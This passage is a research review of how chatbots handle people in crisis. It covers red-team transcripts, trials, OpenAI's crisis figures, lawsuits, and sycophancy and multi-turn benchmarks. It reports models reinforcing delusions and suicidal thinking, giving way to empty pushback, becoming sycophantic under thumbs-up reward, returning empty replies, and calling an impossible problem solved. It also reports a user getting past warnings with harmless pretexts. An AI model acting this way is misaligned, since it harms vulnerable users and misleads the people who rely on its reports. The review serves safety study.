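Automatic filters can make things worse. One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of all conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the person was becoming more agitated and only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals would have recorded each empty reply as a safe answer.

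### Longer conversations and delusions

Scores fell from 74.2% in single exchanges to 68.5% in longer conversations. Nearly all the longer ones had only three messages from the user, so this is weak evidence about how models respond to someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for months. The longer cases may also have been harder. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to mark each turn to find where replies got worse, but the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, and the team dropped the analysis. The scoring rule may also account for some of the drop. The team read 200 conversations, and in about a fifth of the longer ones, the model had offered a way to get help earlier but left it out of its last reply.

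In a separate set of 20 transcripts, each about 40 exchanges long, trained testers deliberately tried to draw a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, into harmful behaviour. They succeeded in 18. The model was sycophantic in 15 transcripts, encouraged emotional dependence in 10, and reinforced psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality, in 10. Ordinary users aren't trying to make the model fail, so these results don't measure how often it fails in normal use. They do show that a model that passes the usual single-message tests can still be drawn into harmful behaviour over an hour. Models also tend to become less accurate in long chats, which could add to the problem.

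People with delusions need a different kind of reassurance. Someone who is certain that their phone is watching them is truly afraid, and a chatbot can acknowledge that fear without agreeing that the phone is watching. *DelusionEval* (2026) lists earlier tests of whether chatbots do this. In one, every model reinforced the simulated person's delusions. None of the tests used records of real people talking to chatbots, which the paper points out as a weakness.

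The simulation in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) is at least more informative. A language model plays 30 invented people over 16 turns, and their distress follows several courses. Each person appears once with a delusional belief and once without it, so a difference in the chatbot's safety can be attributed to the delusion rather than the distress. The paper also compares two remedies, giving the chatbot a standing safety instruction and having it assess whether the user is delusional before it replies. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds its simulated users from the posts of real Reddit users, some of whom had used language that suggested delusions, and tracks whether such language increases as the simulated users talk to a chatbot.

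The simulated people in both studies may behave differently from real people, as in the Oxford medical trial, where a model playing the patient did much better than real participants. A simulated person in crisis may explain their feelings too clearly, and a simulated delusion may grow or fade because of the habits of the model playing the person.

### Trials of chatbots built for support

Very few trials have measured whether people get better. The best known, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025), tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on conversations written by experts to follow established therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait.

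Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5 points. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also fell more in the Therabot group. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

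This is much better evidence of benefit than a compassion rating, because participants rated their own symptoms. However, the comparison group got nothing, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effects of regular attention or expecting to improve. An earlier trial had a somewhat fairer comparison. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 students either two weeks with Woebot, a chatbot that mostly followed a script, or an electronic book about depression, and depression fell more in the Woebot group.

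Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and could contact a participant who seemed to be in danger or correct the chatbot when it gave a bad answer. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human supervision, in people who had signed up for treatment and weren't in an emergency. It is weak evidence about unsupervised use of ChatGPT in a crisis, and it was far too small to show an effect on suicide, which is rare.

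### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

Most people in distress who talk to a chatbot use a general-purpose one. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood (reported in The Star, *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations*, 2025). By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). If the shares hadn't changed, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

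These are the company's estimates, based on software that searches text for signs of distress. The software can flag a novelist writing about a distressed character and miss a person who only hints at their own distress. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many of its 900 million users would already have been ill.

OpenAI retrained its default model at the same time, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. On difficult test conversations, the share of replies that met those standards rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania and from 77% to 91% for suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Outside experts found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies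 from the new model than from GPT-4o.

The retraining very probably helped, but the test scores overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the new mental health tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. A model's replies vary between attempts, so even the old model would probably have done better on a second try at questions chosen because it had failed them. Because the tests focus on these difficult cases, the failure rate in ordinary use should also be lower than the remaining 8–9%.

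Those percentages also measure agreement with OpenAI's own idea of a good reply. According to Platformer, its clinicians disagreed about whether a reply was desirable up to 29% of the time. Some of that disagreement was probably about how strongly to urge someone to seek outside help, which also divided the models and the clinicians in *DistressBench*.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. It also said that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. OpenAI has since introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of danger forward within a conversation and into later ones. These address a failure that Moore and colleagues found on a much smaller scale, between two sentences.

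OpenAI has also tried to involve other people. It added parental controls in September 2025 and later let adults name a trusted contact, a feature described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. A trusted contact could help where a phone number wouldn't, because the person in crisis doesn't have to make the first call. This works only if the person chose a contact while well and the software recognises the danger.

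### The lawsuits as case reports

The lawsuits over ChatGPT describe months of real conversation, which no benchmark covers. Like a doctor's report of one patient, they can reveal a danger that no study was looking for, but they can't show how common it is or prove what caused it. They also give only one side's account, and the lawyers choose which messages to quote.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to affirming his suicidal thoughts, giving him dangerous information and discouraging him from confiding in his family. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was working as designed when it validated whatever Adam said. Courthouse News lists seven legal claims, including wrongful death, negligence and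 failure to warn.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death and blamed it on his misuse of the platform, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. In its court filing, the company said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got past its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

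As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable for his death. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still say things between those messages that make a person less likely to call it. If both accounts are right on these points, the case shows why counting referrals, or scoring only one reply as some benchmarks do, is a poor measure of safety.

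On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raines' case with other cases about ChatGPT and put them on hold. There were 12 cases at that point, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

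In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had announced its retrained model. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The lawsuit alleges that when Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the allegations are accurate, the retraining didn't prevent this kind of failure, but one case can't show whether such failures have become rarer.

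Other suits concern delusions. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid beliefs of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate has filed a separate federal suit over his death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause that suit while the state case proceeded, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned which court should hear the claims and made no finding about what ChatGPT did to Soelberg.

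Much of the litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless, so the families want ChatGPT treated as a product, while OpenAI argues that it is a service. The families have one encouraging precedent in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a court treated another company's chatbot as a product (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). That was an early ruling on whether the claims could proceed, and it doesn't bind the judge in San Francisco.

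The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it was trying to make users dependent. A state may be able to win a case over misleading safety claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest thing for the families to establish.

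## Tests of whether models hold to the facts under pressure

OpenAI has conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation with someone in distress. Researchers have studied similar failures with exam questions, sums and medical cases, where right answers are easier to tell from wrong ones. In some tests, a user insists that the model is wrong. In others, the model receives information in pieces over a long conversation. In a third kind, the facts change, contradict one another or are unknown, so no confident answer is justified.

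### How a pushback test works

In a pushback test, the model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and the model answers again. The objection can be as simple as "Are you sure?" SycEval, a 2025 test described in *FIGS* (2026), uses objections of four strengths: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument and a made-up citation.

The usual measure is the share of its initially correct answers that a model abandons when challenged. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 medical questions correctly. If the user then challenges every answer and the model abandons 12 of the 80 correct ones, the rate is 12 ÷ 80 = 15%.

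But the same challenge may also lead the model to fix mistakes. If it corrects 8 of its 20 wrong answers, its correction rate is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%, and it ends with 80 − 12 + 8 = 76 right answers. Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when challenges help overall. They do so if the model's initial accuracy is below

correction rate ÷ (correction rate + rate of giving way),

which is 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 73%, in this example. The model started at 80%, so the challenges did harm. A weaker model with the same two rates and 60 right answers would lose 9 and gain 16.

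Some tests count any change of answer as sycophancy, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. SycEval reported an overall rate of about 58%, but *PARROT* (2025) notes that most of those changes were from wrong to right. *FIGS* objects that such a total mixes giving in to empty pressure with accepting a valid correction. The net change in accuracy can also mislead, because it gives every question the same weight. For example, a model that fixed two trivia answers but withdrew one correct instruction to call an ambulance would show a net gain.

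In an emergency, a model should judge an objection by whether it contains new information. A chatbot might tell a resident to leave, and the resident might reply, "The river has never reached our street. Are you sure?" That is little evidence about tonight's flood, and the resident could stay home if the model changes its advice. If the resident instead writes that the sheriff lifted the evacuation order ten minutes ago, the model should check and, if it's true, change its advice.

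### How recent models respond

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, because models sometimes change an answer when merely asked to repeat it. The difference between the results of the two replays is the effect of the objection.

The main questions were 240 short moral dilemmas. In one condition, the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict. In another, the user mildly questioned the answer without proposing a different one.

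| Model | Extra changes after an opposing opinion (pp) | Extra changes after a mild challenge (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model's rank under one kind of objection barely predicts its rank under the other. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts under either. Models changed their verdicts far more often on dilemmas where their answers had varied between attempts, but they sometimes changed consistent answers too. In one case, a narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 preliminary attempts, then called it wrong after the user expressed the opposite opinion.

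Huang and Zhang did not treat the dilemmas' consensus answers as the truth, so they did not count a change of verdict as a mistake. They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when challenged, and at least 85% of the replies with visible working ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without recalculating. In one reply it said it was recalculating, but showed no working and gave a new, wrong value. A single flip rate would not distinguish between the two models' behaviour.

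Nine of the 11 models ran with little or no reasoning, which may have made them look worse than they are in ordinary use. Lee found that room to reason makes a large difference, at least in small models. When Qwen3-4B could write only about 70 words in response to a challenge, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. With room for several hundred words, it corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, even though it also abandoned more right answers (13.6%, up from 8.4%). People in an emergency need short replies, so a system would ideally do this reasoning before it shows the user anything.

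A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how firmly it holds to a correct answer. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), an engineering test where a student wrongly doubts correct work, models differed more in their resistance to the student than in their ability to solve the problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found only a weak link between skill at probability problems and resistance to misleading suggestions. Models sometimes change an answer because they didn't know it in the first place, rather than to defer to the user. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) attributes most of one small model's failures to not knowing the answer, and most of another's to giving up answers it did know.

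It's unclear whether sycophancy is declining. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models and those trained to reason gave way less than others in the same family. But Губайловский writes in a Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, that a Stanford team retested 50 reported model behaviours on 20 models, the newest from late 2026. The team found that sycophancy was one of only three behaviours that had grown stronger, while nearly half had practically disappeared. These results can both be right, since "sycophancy" covers flattery and taking sides as well as dropping correct answers.

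### How training on approval can produce agreement

Post-training often includes rewarding a model for replies that people like. Developers collect ratings or comparisons of replies, turn them into a score, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. But people can like a reply for being agreeable as well as for being right.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reviews earlier research that traced sycophancy partly to human raters preferring replies that agree with the user. Suppose a man writes that his chest pain is surely indigestion. One reply agrees and suggests an antacid, and another says it could be a heart attack and tells him to call an ambulance. If raters don't know which is right and choose the comforting reply 60% of the time, training will favour it. After thousands of similar comparisons, the model may learn a general habit of agreeing.

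An experiment published in *Science* in March 2026 shows why user ratings are a risky guide. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Jason Lee, 2026), a Korean explanation of the research, reports that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49 percentage points more often than people did. Among 2,405 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trained a model on those reactions would be rewarding sycophancy.

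OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best documented case of sycophancy in a commercial product, an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

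The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account was written after the fact and covers several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the effect came from the buttons. OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations increased sycophancy in some cases.

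OpenAI's checks before release failed in a similar way, because they relied partly on user approval, which had also helped to train the model. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

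### When information arrives in pieces

People rarely describe a problem completely in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform as a result. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving sums, and cut each into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

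In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will give three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which leaves a gain of 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. The model has to change an answer that was reasonable before the user mentioned the melting.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was an average of 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on the sums and from 93.0 to 46.0 on the database tasks. Performance fell even when the conversation had only two turns. When all the pieces were in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had not removed much information.

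The models also became much less predictable. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. They also gave less weight to information from the middle of the conversation.

The team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some lost only 10–20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on two recent models and found losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. These are points on a 100-point scale, so they can't be compared with the percentages. Laban suspects that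 losses are larger in real use, because users change their minds. But users may also notice a mistake and point it out.

For example, someone in an apartment block might ask a chatbot whether to leave during a flood. They say they live on the third floor, and the chatbot advises staying upstairs. Two messages later, they mention a relative whose ventilator runs on mains electricity. The flood may cut the power, so following the earlier advice could be fatal, but a model that builds on its own answers may only suggest charging a phone.

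*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in emergency triage. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read conversations between a nurse and a patient and rated the urgency on a five-level scale. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), with larger penalties for larger mistakes. Claude scored 0.70 when given the complete hospital record.

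On 50 of the conversations, the models could choose when to give their rating. Claude scored 0.22, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and the best model scored 0.30. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same conversations, so these contained enough information to rate urgency accurately. The clinicians usually waited longer before deciding. In a larger set of conversations, removing the opening exchange, in which patients give their main complaint, changed the models' ratings, but removing later parts hardly did. A model could therefore give a caller who reports stomach pain and only later mentions fainting the same urgency rating as a caller with stomach pain alone.

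Language models wrote these conversations, and real patients may talk differently. But *MedRoundsQA* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It turned exam cases into consultations for 15 models, which were much less accurate than when they were given written records. In matched simulations, resident physicians were nearly twice as accurate as the models and needed fewer turns.

### Missing facts and stated confidence

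Sometimes the right response is to say that a question has no answer yet. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested whether models do this, using 30 flawed problems. When simply told to solve them, Claude Opus 5 rejected only 12 in one run, although it had rejected between 23 and 29 in earlier runs. When the researchers changed only the answer form, which includes a field for the problem's status, it rejected all 30. A model can apparently notice a flaw and still complete the task because the form seems to call for a solution. Software that asks a model for an evacuation route should therefore let it report that no safe route is known.

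Users need to know how far to rely on a model's answers. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 answers it calls "90% certain" are right. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. One reason for a mismatch is that the model generates its stated confidence as text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that learning how people talk when they feel sure doesn't teach a model how often they are right.

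In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small open models answered only 16–29% of questions on a hard test correctly, and their stated confidence averaged 60–78 points above their accuracy. Leading models are far more accurate, but *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested them, found that accuracy and calibration can diverge substantially between model families. The most accurate model's stated confidence is therefore not necessarily the most reliable.

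Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several signals of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model assigned internally to the possible answers were the best calibrated, followed by words such as "probably" and then by the confidence it stated as a number. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages studied. They argue that people interpret such words vaguely, and differently from one language to another. A translated warning that a dam will "probably" hold might therefore give two neighbours different ideas of the danger.

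There is less evidence on how hedging affects what people do. A confident tone persuaded one participant in the Oxford medical trial. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, admitting uncertainty was correlated with weaker persuasion, but may not have caused it. If hedging does weaken advice, an overconfident model would be more persuasive than a cautious one even on the questions where it is least reliable. It could tell a family that a flooded road is open, and they might drive into the water. A chatbot that hedges everything could leave them waiting for certainty. The bomb-threat example in the warning literature avoids both problems by admitting uncertainty about the bomb while giving a clear instruction to leave the building.

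### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy to try for giving way under pressure is to tell the model not to change its answer without a reason. When Ook Lee tried this with Qwen3-4B, it had no measurable effect. Altering the model's internal activity as it ran did stop the model from abandoning right answers (from 6.1% to zero), but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and it became no more accurate. The test left no room for reasoning, which seems to be when the two behaviours are hardest to separate.

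Further training may reduce sycophancy more precisely. Earlier work reviewed in *Not One Belief* reduced it by training on simple artificial examples, and *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reduced it in two small Gemma models by retraining only the neurons most closely linked to it. Such a model would still need to accept valid corrections, such as a user's report that a road is newly blocked, and a test that measures only agreement can't show whether it does.

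Repeating the facts helps when they are scattered across a conversation. When Laban and colleagues ended each conversation with a message restating everything the user had said, GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when given the full instruction at the start. Restating the facts at every turn raised the score only to 65.3, though this is more practical because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Making the model's word choice less random helped little. The researchers recommend asking the model to summarise the requests and starting a new chat with the summary. In an emergency, the user should check the summary for anything missing, if there is time.

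Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the last message again. This raised the average score by 2.7 points but lowered scores on programming tasks by 13.3. Deleting every earlier reply removes useful work as well as mistakes.

Looking up facts doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that some systems retrieved the evidence they needed but failed to use it across turns. Combining the messages closed the gap completely for some of these systems. An assistant connected to official alerts could still fail if it didn't use an earlier message saying which side of the river the user was on.

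Models also gave more accurate first answers when the diagnostic question came after more of the evidence, with improvements of up to 62.6% in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Waiting for more evidence suits a diagnosis better than a cardiac arrest, where the delay could be fatal. A chatbot could give the urgent instruction immediately and keep asking questions about everything else.

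Training can also bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the small model Llama-3-8B was right about 35% of the time but stated an average confidence of 87%. After training, its average confidence was 40% and its accuracy was about 36%. Its answers were hardly more accurate, but a user in a crisis could now tell from its stated confidence that it was often wrong and that it would be better to call the emergency number.
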